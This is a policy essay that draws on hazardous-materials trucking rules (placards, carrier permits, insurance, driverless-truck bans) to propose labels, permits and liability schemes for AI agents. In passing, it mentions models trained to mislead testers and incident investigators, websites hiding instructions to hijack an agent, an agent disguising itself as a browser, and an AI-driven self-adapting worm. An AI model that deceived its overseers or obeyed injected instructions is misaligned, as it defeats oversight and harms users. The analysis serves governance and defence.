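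The EU register will cover many high-risk systems but, like the high-risk category itself, it won't rank them by how severe a failure could be. The laboratory's agent probably wouldn't appear in it.

Incident reporting has advanced further. California law requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as an incident under that law only if it results in death or bodily injury, so developers might not have to report a break-in like the ones Anthropic disclosed in 2026, even though a hazmat regulator would want to hear about a near miss of that kind.

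New York's RAISE Act establishes an office to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang argue that reports will be unreliable until someone sets standards for what they contain and how investigators analyze incidents. They also want reports from companies throughout the supply chain, because the developer of a model that anyone can download can't observe what happens to it. Because the law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, Matias and Zhang recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

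Training by trial and error can reward an AI model for misleading the people who test it or investigate an incident, a problem that truck inspectors don't have. No reliable method exists to prevent this. Incident reports, like monitoring, should therefore rely on outside records such as network logs.

### Attackers, forgeries and too many warnings

A public list of water utilities that let an agent set chemical doses would help an attacker in much the same way as a placard does. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this by putting critical infrastructure systems in national registers instead of the main EU database. Selective disclosure is also easier for software than for trucks. A placard has to be visible to volunteer firefighters whom nobody can identify in advance, so everyone else can see it too. An agent can encrypt its label so that only the service it is sent to can read it.

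However, the operator of a malicious website who learned that an agent could buy DNA might hide instructions in a page to exploit the agent's account. The agent should therefore give most websites only an identifier and a contact, and reserve details of its permissions for services that need them, such as the DNA supplier.

Forged labels are easier to prevent than inaccurate ones. A signature makes it hard to impersonate an operator without stealing its key, and including the time and destination in the signed message prevents someone from copying an old label onto a new request. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the label is accurate. The oil that burned at Lac-Mégantic came from a genuine shipper whose paperwork gave the wrong packing group. An outside evaluator could sign the danger grade separately, so that the operator couldn't choose its own.

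Dropping the label is easier than forging it. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity responded that the agent had the same permissions as the person using it. Whoever is right, the dispute shows why operators might hide even harmless agents. Websites may block labeled agents for commercial reasons unrelated to safety.

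Criminals have stronger reasons to leave off the label. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. Anyone who released such a worm would leave it unlabeled, so services can't assume that an unlabeled agent is safe. They could let unlabeled agents read public pages but require a valid label, or proof that a person is in charge, before accepting an order or a change to machinery. Similarly, a trucking carrier may not move a load that needs placards until they are in place.

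Too many warnings can be as harmful as too few. Suppose a DNA supplier receives 5,000 orders a week from agents, 25 of them from top-tier agents, and its staff can examine 100 orders closely. If every agent whose model has advanced biological knowledge carried the same warning, 4,000 orders might arrive with it. If staff picked 100 of those at random, they would examine fewer than one of the 25 on average. If only top-tier agents carried the warning, staff could examine all 25 and still have time for suspicious orders without one.

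A narrower warning is therefore better if the tier is accurate. Regulators could also copy the ban on false placards and stop operators from giving every agent the top-tier label to avoid blame. They would need separate labels for different dangers, because a supplier couldn't tell from a general "high-risk AI" label, which is like the "DANGEROUS" placard, whether to worry about the DNA sequence or about an attack on its ordering system.

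### Who should read the laboratory agent's label

The university's biology agent needs a label that leads at least four groups to act differently.

| Reader | What the label should show | What the reader would do |
|---|---|---|
| DNA supplier | The agent's tier, the laboratory, and whether a person approved the order | Telephone a named scientist before shipping an unusual order |
| University biosafety officer | The model, tools and permissions | Review the agent again before it gets new tools or wider purchasing rights |
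| University network staff | The agent's identifier and permitted destinations | Block other connections and disconnect the agent if it attempts them |
| Model developer | The laboratory and any exemption from safety filters | Watch for misuse of the exemption and warn the laboratory about faults |

A scientific journal's website needs only the agent's identifier. Knowing that the agent could also order DNA wouldn't change how the journal's staff handle a request for a published paper, and they would soon learn to ignore a warning that never affected their work.

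The supplier is the label's most important reader because it can stop an order before any DNA ships. It would still have to screen every sequence, including those ordered by a person. The label matters most when screening misses a dangerous sequence, and SecureBio's tests of Astra produced one design that seemed able to evade screening. A supplier that knew an agent had designed the sequence and ordered it without approval could ask the scientist what the DNA was for. If nobody at the laboratory could explain the order, the supplier could hold it and ask the biosafety officer to suspend the agent's account.

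The label would need the same care as the placards on an emptied tank. If the university closed the agent's purchasing account, it should keep the top-tier label until someone confirmed that the agent could no longer place orders through a saved password or a second account.

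## Qualifying the carrier: permits, training and insurance

A placard shows a fire crew what a truck is carrying, but not whether the company maintains its brakes or gives its drivers enough rest. US law tries to address this before the trip by requiring more of companies and drivers as their cargo becomes more dangerous. AI developers have also started to vet some of their customers, but they mostly check who the customers are, not how safely they work.

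### From registration to permit

The lowest requirement is registration. Companies that ship or carry placarded loads generally have to give PHMSA their details and pay a fee. PHMSA then knows who is in the business, but it hasn't tested them.

Training covers everyone whose work affects the safety of the cargo, from the warehouse worker who fills drums to the driver. They learn to recognize hazards, do their jobs correctly, protect themselves and notice security threats. The employer arranges the training, tests the employee and keeps the record, with no government examiner involved. A new employee can work for up to 90 days before finishing the training, but only under the direct supervision of someone already trained.

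The driver of a placarded truck also needs a hazmat endorsement on a commercial driver's license. The state gives a written test, and the Transportation Security Administration checks the driver's fingerprints, criminal record, immigration status and any links to terrorism. A conviction for murder or terrorism disqualifies a driver permanently, and one for robbery or arson does so for several years. Drivers repeat the security check at least every five years. The check may keep a chlorine truck away from someone who would misuse it, but it is a poor measure of driving skill.

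Carriers of the more dangerous cargoes must write a security plan that covers staff, access to the cargo and the journey. Under eCFR's *Hazardous materials safety permits*, no one may transport the listed materials, which are the most dangerous, without a safety permit.

### Which cargoes need a permit

The list below comes from FMCSA's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2004), the rule that created the permit, and is still in force with small changes.

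| Cargo | Amount that requires a permit |
|---|---|
| Radioactive material | A shipment large enough for the special routing rules |
| The more dangerous explosives (Divisions 1.1 to 1.3) | More than 25 kilograms |
| Blasting agents (Division 1.5) | Any amount that needs placards |
| Inhalation poisons in zone A | More than 1 liter in a package |
| Inhalation poisons in zone B, such as chlorine | Any bulk container, meaning one above about 450 liters |
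| Inhalation poisons in zones C and D | A container of at least 13,248 liters (3,500 gallons) |
| Compressed or liquefied natural gas and methane | A container of at least 13,248 liters |

The amount that requires a permit rises as toxicity falls, so a bottle of a zone A liquid can need the same permit as a large tank of a zone D gas. A tank truck of gasoline needs no permit. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Hazardous Materials Safety Permit Program Implementation* (2014), Congress chose the core of the list of materials that need a permit in 1990, and FMCSA later added those that would do the most harm if terrorists released them.

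The top tier is small. In 2012, the department counted almost 11,000 carriers of placarded cargo, of which 1,497 held permits. FMCSA's latest estimate is 1,142 companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Hazardous Materials Permit Records Renewal Proposed*.

### What the carrier has to show

The Code of Federal Regulations requires a permit holder to have a "Satisfactory" safety rating. FMCSA gives ratings after a compliance review, in which investigators examine a company's records on drivers' hours, maintenance, licenses, insurance and accidents. A company rated Satisfactory has working management controls that suit its size and type of business. A company with the middle rating, "Conditional", can still haul freight such as furniture but can't get a permit.

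The carrier must also certify that it has a security program, including a plan for keeping in contact with its drivers. It must be registered with PHMSA and carry enough insurance. It must stay out of the worst 30 percent nationally for crashes and for out-of-service orders, which inspectors issue when a driver or vehicle is too unsafe to continue.

A new company has no rating, so FMCSA can give it a 180-day temporary permit while it arranges a review, and can extend the permit by 60 days if the review is late. The company still has to meet the limits on crashes and out-of-service orders.

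FMCSA suspends a permit the first time a carrier breaks the conditions and revokes it the second time, after which the carrier must wait a year for a new one. It can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Of the 2,875 carriers that received permits in the program's first eight years or so, only seven had them revoked, and five of those were already suspended and going out of business. Staff usually telephoned companies with missing paperwork before a suspension took effect. The small number of revocations could mean that permit holders were careful or that FMCSA was reluctant to use its strongest penalty.

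### The trouble with "the worst 30 percent"

FMCSA could not apply the 30 percent rule literally. About 94 percent of active carriers had no crashes in 2012, so a single crash would have put a company in the worst 30 percent. According to FMCSA's *Motor Carrier Hazardous Materials Safety Permits Study* (2018), the agency ranked only carriers with at least two crashes over two years and based the limit on that group. It used a similar method for out-of-service orders.

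| Measure | All carriers, 2012 | Permit holders, 2012 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 100 trucks | 1.98 | 1.92 | 13.6 |
| Driver inspections ending in an out-of-service order | 4.68% | 1.56% | 9.68% |
| Vehicle inspections ending in one | 18.87% | 11.10% | 33.33% |
| Hazmat inspections ending in one | 3.59% | 1.43% | 6.82% |

The crash limit is therefore about seven times the average for permit holders, so a company could have crashes far more often than its competitors and still qualify.

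In December 2010, five trade associations petitioned FMCSA to change the limits. Their members mostly made hazardous products and delivered them in their own trucks. The associations argued that with four separate limits, each aimed at the worst 30 percent, FMCSA could reject well over 30 percent of applicants. But if all 1,497 permit holders had applied for renewal on January 1, 2013, only 67 (4.5 percent) would have failed.

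Their complaint about small companies was stronger. A rural fertilizer dealer might have only three inspections in a year, and two bad ones would put it over the limit. With two hazmat out-of-service orders, the dealer would need 30 inspections in total to bring its rate below 6.82 percent, and that might take a decade. Inspection practices also varied between states, and a carrier that failed at renewal had no working way to appeal. FMCSA also recalculated the limits every two years, so carriers couldn't be sure what standard they would have to meet next. In 2012, it fixed the limits at the current figures.

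Separate limits can also pick out the wrong companies. The 2018 study ranked permit holders by how far they were from average on all four measures combined. Carrier 71 had a very high crash rate but few out-of-service orders. Carrier 10 was within every limit but did poorly on all four measures, and it ranked as worse overall. Whether carrier 10 was worse depends on how much more a crash should count than a faulty brake light, but the ranking counted the four measures equally.

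In 2015, FMCSA stopped using the limits to decide renewals, and they now apply only to new applicants and holders of temporary permits (FMCSA, 2016). For everyone else, the agency checks safety scores monthly and investigates any carrier whose scores are too high for three months in a row, or that has had no scores for four years and no recent rating. The carrier loses its permit only if the investigators find that it is unsafe. This is fairer to small companies and probably catches more of the dangerous ones, but it requires investigators.

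### Whether permits prevent crashes

Before the program began, several commenters doubted that it would help. The California Highway Patrol and the chemical company Air Products argued that a permit would not itself improve public safety. FMCSA agreed that the benefit would come from the permit's conditions and the power to withdraw it. FMCSA (2014) predicted that the rule would prevent seven crashes a year and save about $3.6 million.

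Permit holders have better records than other hazmat carriers. In the 2012 data, they had 10 percent fewer crashes per truck and 61 percent fewer hazmat inspections that ended in an out-of-service order. But they were better than average before they got permits, so the difference mostly reflects which companies apply and qualify.

The 2018 study also compared the same companies in the year before and the year after their first permit. Crashes fell from 2.62 to 2.52 per 100 trucks, or about 4 percent, and all three out-of-service rates fell by 1 to 3 percent. The improvement remained among companies that got permits between 2005 and 2007, before the recession reduced crashes across the industry.

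This is weak evidence, because the study had no comparison group of similar companies without permits. Crashes per truck can also fall without anyone driving more safely. After getting permits, the companies had 1.1 percent more crashes and 5.3 percent more trucks. If they drove the added trucks only a fifth as much as the others, perhaps because many arrived late in the year, crashes per mile didn't fall.

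FMCSA's predicted reduction of seven crashes would be hard to confirm even with a better study of total crashes. Permit holders had about 120,000 trucks and 2,600 crashes a year, and most of those crashes presumably involved ordinary cargo. The yearly total would typically vary by about 50 through chance alone, so a reduction of seven would be undetectable. The disasters that justify the permit are even rarer than these crashes. No published evaluation seems to isolate the permit's effect on crashes or on catastrophic releases.

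### How much insurance a truck carries

Insurance requirements also rise with the danger of the cargo, but in only a few steps. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial responsibility, minimum levels* requires at least $750,000 for ordinary freight carried by for-hire trucks, $5 million for the most dangerous cargoes, and $1 million for most other hazardous materials. J. J. Keller's *Financial responsibility, minimum levels* (2025) reproduces guidance that applies the $1 million minimum to any quantity of oil, including gasoline.

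The insurance levels don't quite match the permit list. A carrier needs $5 million of cover to haul chlorine in a tank of more than 3,500 gallons but only $1 million for a smaller tank, even though both require a permit.

None of these amounts would pay for a disaster. If an evacuation the size of Mississauga's cost $200 million, a $5 million policy would cover one-fortieth of it, before any payment for deaths or injuries. The minimums date from the 1980s, and inflation has since removed about two-thirds of their value. They ensure that victims of an ordinary crash get paid and give insurers some reason to charge careless companies more. Protection against a catastrophe has to come mostly from the permit conditions.

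A less familiar rule is a more useful model for AI. Truck insurers commonly attach to the policy a federal form that requires them to pay injured members of the public even if the policy excludes the accident. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the trucking company, so the company, rather than the victim, bears the risk of a dispute over the policy's wording.

### Vetted users of dangerous models

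The closest AI equivalent of a permit is a program that gives approved users access to abilities a developer blocks for everyone else. OpenAI launched one for cybersecurity, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and OpenAI keeps its most permissive models for people who go through further vetting. In April, it said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

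Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. It chose about a dozen large companies and groups as its first partners, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model, to approved business customers in the United States. These customers had to be doing legitimate research, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff.

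These checks are more like a driver's background check than a review of the trucking company. They can exclude an anonymous criminal, but a verified employee of a respectable firm might still leave an agent running with a stolen password. The biology program comes closer to hazmat law because it also considers how the customer controls its staff.

Developers can withdraw access much faster than FMCSA can suspend a permit, since they only have to close an account. However, a rejected customer has no right to a review by anyone outside the company. A customer removed by one developer can also apply to another, which may not know about the removal. A trucking company can't do this, because its permit number is on a public website. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have published how many applicants they rejected, how many users they removed, or how often approved users caused harm, so outsiders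 can't tell whether the vetting works.

The developers also profit from the customers they approve. Their decisions may still be right, but shippers of chlorine are in a similar position, and the law doesn't leave them to decide which carriers are safe.

### Models that anyone can download

Vetting works only while the developer controls access. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them and run the model privately. The developer can't check who these users are, see what they do or withdraw the model later. Users can also retrain the model so it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

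Hazmat law offers a partial answer, because its permit rule applies to whoever moves the cargo, regardless of who sold it. A law could require a permit for anyone who puts an AI agent in charge of a city's water treatment, even if the agent runs on a downloaded model. Regulators know where the water plants are and can inspect them, so downloadable weights do little to weaken a permit requirement for agents that are dangerous because of what they control.

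Open-weight models greatly weaken carrier qualification as a safeguard against misuse of dangerous knowledge. Someone planning an attack at home with a downloaded model won't apply for a permit, and no inspector will visit. The last chance to keep the model from that person is before the developer publishes the weights, which is a decision about the cargo rather than the carrier. Once the weights are public, society has to rely on other barriers, such as DNA suppliers' screening of orders.

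### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

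Part of their case is that a company's spending is a better trigger for rules than a model's training compute or abilities, because spending changes more slowly than models do and officials can measure it more easily. They point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in a California bill of that year. They also worry that if dangerous abilities triggered the rules, a developer could avoid the rules by not looking for those abilities.

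The other part is that danger can come from outside a single model. A thief might steal a developer's secret training method, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems, and no test of a model would reveal either weakness. Two models could also be more dangerous together, for example if a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons worked with a weaker model that had it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. They contrast both with drug companies, whose pills don't usually become more dangerous after leaving the factory.

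They are also skeptical of rules based on use, and criticize a 2025 Texas bill as an example. Because an algorithm decides who sees a job advertisement on social media, the bill might have required a small business to write a risk assessment before posting one.

Carrier qualification already regulates companies in much the way Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for AI. The safety rating covers the whole business, so a crash involving a truckload of furniture counts against a company that wants to haul chlorine. But whether a company needs a permit depends on its cargo, not its size, so a firm with one chlorine truck needs one even though a parcel company with 50,000 vans doesn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a similar mixture, in which a model triggers rules that then cover the company's risky activities in general.

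For grading by worst-case severity, the mixture is better than a spending threshold alone. The water utility will never spend $1 billion on AI research, and the supplier of its agent might not either. Ball and Ramakrishnan write about the most advanced developers and don't claim to cover every operator, so their proposal could coexist with a permit for operators. California's SB 53 already combines the two kinds of trigger for developers. Its heaviest duties apply to those that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

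### Who pays when an agent causes harm

If the water utility's agent poisoned people, the victims might sue the utility, the company that supplied the agent, and the developer of its model. The developer's contract would probably limit what it owed the other two, and a court might have to work out whose mistake it was. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps in legal liability for agents remain, especially for model developers.

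Europe's new product liability rules are due to apply from December 9, 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove that it was defective but not that its maker was careless. The rules don't require the maker to be insured, and they exempt free and open-source software developed outside a business.

Some insurers have been moving to exclude AI from their cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced an optional clause for general business liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. For other kinds of policy, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. An operator may therefore wrongly believe that its insurance covers its agent.

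Others have started to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that pays if an AI product performs much worse than it did when they assessed it. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. This suits frequent, measurable mistakes like those of the office assistant, but not a disaster that has never happened, because the insurer has no record to base a price on.

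A regulator could still require higher minimum cover for higher tiers, perhaps $1 million for the office assistant and much more for an agent that controls a water supply. It could also adopt the trucking rule that policy exclusions don't apply to claims by injured members of the public. At some point, though, no insurer would sell a large enough policy, and requiring one would amount to a ban.

US nuclear law deals with the same problem by making reactor owners share the cost of a large accident. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits their liability to about that amount. If 200 water utilities each promised to pay $5 million in the event of an accident, they could cover the $1 billion of harm in the earlier example without paying anything beforehand.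 They would also have a reason to care about each other's safety.

A pool would be less reliable for AI than for reactors if most of its members used the same model, because many of them could have accidents at once. Each would then have to pay for the others' accidents while dealing with its own. The pool would need either a limit on how many members depended on one model or money from outside the industry.

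### The missing safety record

Trucking companies differ from AI operators most in the data available about them. Police report truck crashes, and government inspectors examine trucks at the roadside, so a carrier has a record that it didn't write itself. Inspectors checked permit holders' trucks and drivers more than 100,000 times in 2011. Nobody inspects AI agents' permissions and logs at random. Where the law requires incident reports, they mostly come from developers. An operator that reports ten incidents may be more careless than one that reports none, or it may just be more honest.

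AI also lacks an agreed measure of exposure. FMCSA can divide a carrier's crashes by its number of trucks, but a regulator comparing two AI operators would have no obvious number to divide by. The regulator would also have to decide whether a mistaken email and a mistaken chemical dose each count as one incident.

Trucking data have gaps too. In 2011, 417 of the 1,497 permit holders had no roadside inspections. FMCSA therefore fully investigates any carrier that goes four years without enough data. Investigators can find out whether a company trains its staff, repairs its equipment and responds to warnings even if it has never had a crash. An AI regulator could start with similar reviews and add surprise tests with planted errors. It could not justify setting a limit at the worst 30 percent until it had several years of comparable results.

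### A permit for the water utility

Suppose the city's water utility applies for a permit to let its agent set chemical doses. The utility would first register the agent and give the regulator a contact who can stop it. US states already require the people who run public water systems to be trained and certified, so the new training could focus on how the agent fails, how to overrule it, and how to run the plant without it.

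The background check would apply to the few people who can change the agent's permissions or the limits on the dosing controller, including any who work for the supplier. An engineer who only watches the screen wouldn't need it.

The regulator would then review the utility's management, much as FMCSA reviews a carrier. It would ask who approved the agent's permissions, what happened after the last false alarm, and whether anyone tests the controller's limits. If the utility passed the basic checks, it could get a 180-day temporary permit, during which the agent would propose doses and an engineer would enter them.

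Even if the agent ran for all 4,320 hours without proposing a dangerous dose, the regulator could be 95 percent confident only that it would propose one less than about once every 60 days. The separate controller, the water tests and the staff would still have to prevent nearly all the harm. The trial's main purpose would be to show whether the engineers noticed errors that the regulator had planted.

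Suspending the permit would be harder than in trucking. When FMCSA suspends a chlorine carrier, the customer can hire another one, but a city can't go without water while its utility corrects a problem. The utility should therefore get a permit only if it can run the plant without the agent, and should prove it by doing so for a few days every three months. If the utility no longer had enough staff for that, the regulator couldn't suspend the permit without endangering the people the permit was meant to protect.

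If a city-owned utility causes damage that exceeds its insurance cover, it would have to raise its charges or ask the city for money, so the people who drank the water would pay part of their own compensation. An insurance pool that included other cities and the agent's supplier would spread the cost more fairly. A supplier that sells the same agent to many utilities should also need its own permit, because one regulator could check the software more thoroughly than any of the utilities could.

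## Driverless trucks and dangerous cargo

The hazmat endorsement and background check apply to a human driver. If software drives the truck, nobody holds the license, hands over the papers or notices the smell of a leak. Regulators therefore have to decide which cargoes an automated truck may carry. California uses the existing hazmat categories to decide, so its rules are an example of a severity category that limits where an AI system may operate.

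### Where California drew the line

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has barred driverless vehicles from carrying hazardous cargo since April 2018. The ban had little effect of its own on trucks. According to the California Code of Regulations' *Vehicles Excluded from Testing and Deployment*, the state also barred all autonomous vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more, whatever their cargo, and by 2025 the hazmat ban exempted lighter trucks. Read literally, the rules allowed a small automated truck to carry a load requiring hazmat placards.

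In April 2026, the California DMV opened the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks but kept the hazmat ban and dropped the exception for light ones. Its *Order to Adopt* excludes vehicles described in *Vehicle Code section 27903*. That section covers vehicles whose cargo requires placards or markings under federal law, with a few exceptions such as up to 20 pounds of smokeless gunpowder.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department narrowed an earlier draft's exclusion to placarded loads so that it wouldn't accidentally ban routine goods such as household cleaners. Under the federal placarding thresholds, a driverless truck may therefore carry a small load of canned solvent but no chlorine at all.

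The DMV also excludes trucks that carry bulk liquids and require a tank endorsement, even if the liquid is harmless, such as milk. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives no separate reason for this exclusion. Liquid surging in a partly filled tank makes a truck harder to control, so the tank rule probably concerns the difficulty of driving rather than the severity of a crash, which the placard rule addresses.

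Both exclusions cover testing as well as commercial use, and the DMV treats a vehicle as an autonomous test vehicle even when a trained person monitors it from the driver's seat. A company therefore can't let its software drive a chlorine truck on a California road, even with a licensed driver ready to take over.

### What ordinary freight requires

Before a company can test a heavy truck in California with nobody in the driver's seat, its software must drive 500,000 miles on public roads with a test driver on board. At least 100,000 of those miles must be in California, in the conditions where the company intends to operate. The rest can be in other states if the company supplies the same reports that California requires. *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026) reports that commercial use requires another 500,000 miles without a driver.

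The company must also describe its safety case, which has to show that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The DMV lists 14 elements, including the conditions the truck can handle, the tests it has passed, cybersecurity, and communication delays between the truck and its remote staff, but none is specifically about cargo. The department may consult outside experts. It does not prescribe one engineering standard, because it recognizes that no single standard covers automated driving.

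Other requirements help emergency crews. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the vehicle manually. If officials close off an emergency area, the company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size and how fast, where and in what weather its vehicles drive.

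A million test miles is too few to measure how often rare accidents happen. Suppose human drivers have a crash that releases hazardous cargo once every 10 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that its software did no worse, a company would need about 30 million miles without such a crash. The software may also change during testing, so some of the miles may come from a version no longer in use. The DMV records the version at the time of application but calls this only a marker in time, because companies update their software regularly.

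### Duties written for a driver

Federal hazmat rules don't treat automated trucks as a separate category, but many of them assume that someone is on board. In December 2025, PHMSA published an advance notice (docket HM-266) to gather comments on how to adapt the rules before proposing any specific change. Among other things, it asked whether some hazard classes, packing groups or quantities should be off limits to automated vehicles.

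*Driverless Hazmat Trucking* (2026), from the trade publication Tank Transport, lists the practical questions for tank operators, such as who would detect a developing leak and who would secure the scene. The table compares some of a driver's duties with possible substitutes.

| Duty | With a driver | Possible substitute | How the substitute could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide the shipping paper | The driver hands it to an officer or fire crew | The carrier sends an electronic copy | There is no mobile coverage |
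| Attend a truck stopped on a public road | The driver stays on board, or within 100 feet and in sight of it | Remote staff watch through cameras | They can't keep bystanders away |
| Report a spill | The driver or carrier telephones the authorities | The truck sends an automatic alert | The crash destroys the transmitter, or sensors miss a slow leak |
| Check the delivered cargo for leaks | A trained worker looks at it | The recipient looks at it | The recipient doesn't know what to look for |

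Removing people also makes some precautions unnecessary. PHMSA gives the example of dry ice, which is limited on aircraft partly because its vapor could suffocate the crew, a risk that doesn't exist on a drone. The Federal Aviation Administration already lets approved drone companies carry specified hazardous goods if they have a hazmat manual and a training program, and Amazon's drones can deliver products that contain lithium batteries. This experience offers little evidence about tank trucks, but it shows that regulators can approve automated transport one kind of cargo at a time.

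### What "equivalent safety" could mean

A company that can't follow a hazmat rule may apply to PHMSA for a special permit, but it must generally show that its alternative is at least as safe as the rule. By November 2025, PHMSA had received two applications for highly automated transport, both for delivering consumer products by drone, so no applicant had yet asked it to judge whether an automated tank truck was as safe as one with a driver.

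One way to judge equivalence is to replace each duty separately. In October 2026, FMCSA gave driverless trucks a five-year exemption that lets them use flashing beacons instead of the warning triangles that drivers put on the road after a breakdown. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, questioned the beacons' safety (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). Even so, triangles are a simple case because their only purpose is to warn approaching traffic.

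Drivers at a spill do useful things that no rule lists. The state attorneys general's *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a letter on behalf of nine states and the District of Columbia, mentions telling fire crews which way the wind is blowing and whether there is water nearby. A company could find a substitute for every written duty and still leave fire crews without information a driver would have given them.

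Regulators could instead measure results at the scene. For example, they could require that the first fire crew to arrive learn what is in the tank within two minutes in 99 of 100 drills, including drills without mobile coverage. To call that equivalent to having a human driver, they would need to know how quickly fire crews get the same information from drivers. Existing law requires the shipping papers to be readily available but sets no time limit. A driver may also be unconscious or, like the train crew at East Palestine, some distance away with the papers.

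The broadest test is whether total harm would be lower. Suppose that human-driven trucks release their cargo twice in 20 million miles and harm ten people each time, while automated trucks release theirs once in the same distance but harm 25 people because the warning comes late. A regulator that looked only at crash rates would approve the automated trucks, even though they would harm five more people.

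### Who wants what

In comments PHMSA collected in 2018, the Association of American Railroads wanted the agency to look for outdated rules that might hinder automation. It proposed sharing shipping papers electronically and having automated vehicles alert responders immediately with their location and cargo. The National Tank Truck Carriers wanted performance standards that would hold automated and human drivers to the same level of safety, while keeping the current rules for human drivers where feasible.

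The International Association of Fire Fighters took nearly the opposite view, telling PHMSA that automated vehicles should never carry hazardous materials in amounts that require placards, a limit close to California's. But the attorneys general quote another part of the same comments, in which the firefighters said regulators could consider hazardous cargo only after automated vehicles had built "a strong record" with harmless cargo. That is a condition rather than a permanent ban, although the firefighters did not say how long the record should be.

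The attorneys general also want driverless trucks to be proven safe with harmless cargo first. If PHMSA goes ahead anyway, they want a list of permitted and prohibited materials based on risk, and a person in each truck who can take control and talk to responders. They want state and local emergency crews to help design and test the systems, in rural areas as well as cities. They oppose performance standards because the technology is too new and no accepted standards exist.

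But the attorneys general also say that PHMSA should not allow fully driverless hazmat trucks until the systems can replicate the safety functions and emergency coordination that trained drivers provide. That is a test of performance, and the tank truck carriers would apply much the same one, so the two sides disagree less about the final test than about who should write it and what trucks may carry in the meantime.

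The federal government has not settled the matter. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *America Leads* (2026), published on September 3, sets out the department's plans for automated vehicles through 2030. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, explains that the strategy changes no regulations. It says that responders at a driverless hazmat crash would still need cargo information immediately, and that the truck might have to send it automatically. FMCSA had planned to propose its general rules for automated trucks in August, but had not done so when the strategy came out. PHMSA doesn't seem to have proposed a hazmat rule either.

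The performance standards that the tank truck carriers want don't exist yet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle equipment, is still preparing to ask for comments on its first standards for how well automated systems drive. Those standards would cover driving, so PHMSA would still need its own standards for spills.

### Do harmless miles predict a chemical spill?

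A driverless truck's safety record with ordinary freight is good evidence about some parts of hauling dangerous cargo. Software that brakes late with a load of furniture will probably brake late with drums of acid. If automated trucks crashed half as often as human-driven ones over enough miles, regulators would have good reason to expect fewer chemical releases too.

The record is weaker evidence about tank trucks, which handle differently. Companies could learn how they handle by hauling water or milk, but California's ban on bulk liquids rules that out. A company could complete its million miles there without its software ever driving a full tank truck.

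Miles driven with ordinary cargo provide almost no evidence about how a driverless truck would handle a release of dangerous cargo. A furniture truck that overturns doesn't need to detect gas, identify its cargo or warn people downwind. Whether a stop is safe also depends on the cargo. California defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A quiet roadside is usually safe enough for a truckload of furniture, but a leaking chlorine truck that stops next to a school can avoid a crash and still expose people there to the gas. The disaster at Lac-Mégantic began with a train that its crew had parked and left unattended.

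As supporters of a long driving record argue, a driverless truck should first build one with ordinary freight, since a truck that can't carry furniture safely shouldn't carry chlorine. But ordinary miles show little about how the truck would handle a spill. After a few million of them, a regulator would learn more from 50 realistic spill drills than from another million miles of freight.

### Does a ban prevent the learning that would end it?

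California's ban covers even supervised driving, so companies cannot test how automated trucks perform with placarded cargo on the state's roads. They would need such evidence to argue for lifting the ban. The DMV says it may revisit the exclusions as the technology progresses, but it has not said what evidence would persuade it, so a company that wanted to carry chlorine in 2030 wouldn't know what to start measuring now.

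Companies can learn much of what they need to know without putting dangerous cargo under automated control. They could put a water-filled tank on a private test track and time how long fire crews take to identify the supposed cargo and shut off a valve. They could also install leak sensors and automatic alerts on tank trucks that people drive. If the sensors missed leaks that drivers noticed, the companies would find out while the drivers were still there to respond.

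These tests would have limits, because crews in a drill know they are not in danger and companies would be tempted to choose easy scenarios. The attorneys general suggest varying the tests at random, which would help with the second problem. Real leaks on human-driven trucks would show whether the sensors work outside drills, but serious releases are rare enough that this could take years.

Under a better rule, the DMV would keep the ban but publish the conditions for relaxing it. It could first allow automated tank trucks to carry water with a driver on board. Companies that did well on the road and in spill drills could then carry less dangerous placarded goods in packages, still with a driver. The DMV would allow tanks of chlorine last, if at all. These steps would give companies a reason to collect the missing evidence, and a failure at an early stage would do limited harm.

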